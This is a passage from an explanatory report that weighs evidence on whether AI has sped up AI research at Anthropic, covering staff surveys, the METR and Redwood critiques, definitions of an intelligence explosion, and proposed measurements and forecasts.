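Anthropic's staff survey gives the largest estimate of AI's effect on productivity, but Anthropic did not conclude that AI had made overall progress four times as fast. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress by making staff more productive would take an effect roughly ten times larger than it observed. If the observed effect was fourfold, people would have to work about 40 times as fast.

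Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both parts of this argument. It expresses doubt that the fourfold figure is real, and offers a guess that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. A model from the AI Futures Project puts the speedup needed at about eight times. The large gap between five and 40 probably reflects different views of how much researchers have to wait for experiments.

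METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also criticises Anthropic's argument in an earlier risk report. It notes that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately, and that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI can do all of the research. A company that waits for full automation before it looks for an acceleration could miss one.

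METR's autumn study is the strongest evidence that such an acceleration has begun. METR tentatively concluded that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic, which would mean that AI alone had made progress there about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the doubling Anthropic had thought was still far off. Critics who attribute more of the speed-up to faster growth in spending would put AI's share lower, and Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest slower progress.

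Even if METR is right, progress at 1.9 times the old rate is not an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, which requires years of progress in months or less. At the new rate, a year of progress at the old rate takes a little over six months. The increase does not show self-sustaining acceleration either, because Anthropic kept adding compute throughout the period. Showing self-sustaining acceleration would require evidence that the pace was still rising for reasons other than the added compute.

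Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and called for AI companies to slow down together. His statement fits Anthropic's figures if the term is used in Ord's broad sense, but not if it means full automation, as it did when Favaro and Clark, two Anthropic employees, used it three months earlier. By Anthropic's index, Claude has not fully automated any area of research.

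### What would settle it

Most of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in how people read it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes this evidence as patchy and almost all voluntarily disclosed. CSET warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

Several groups have listed measurements that the companies could publish. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed tracking, among other things, the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than labour, which should rise if AI is replacing researchers. They also wanted to know whether AI was speeding up capabilities work more than safety work. The later policy paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues recommends detecting the start of an explosion by measuring both the fraction of research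 contributions that AI produces and the pace at which algorithms improve. Both are useful because AI's share of contributions could rise without faster progress if agents ran worthless experiments, and algorithms could improve faster because of more people or money.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model contributes. A company could give some research teams a new model, leave others with the old one for a few weeks, and compare their results. This would measure the gain per ECI point directly and replace the weakest number in the 15% test. The trial would cost very little compared with a training run, but a short one would miss discoveries whose value took longer to become clear.

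Until someone runs such trials, forecasts are a partial substitute. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. These predictions are closer than they look, because Clark was forecasting an ability, while the METR forecasts were about a rate of growth, which might not triple even if AI could do all the work. The METR forecasts also predate nearly everything the companies have reported about automated research, so asking the same questions again would show how much the past year has changed expert opinion.
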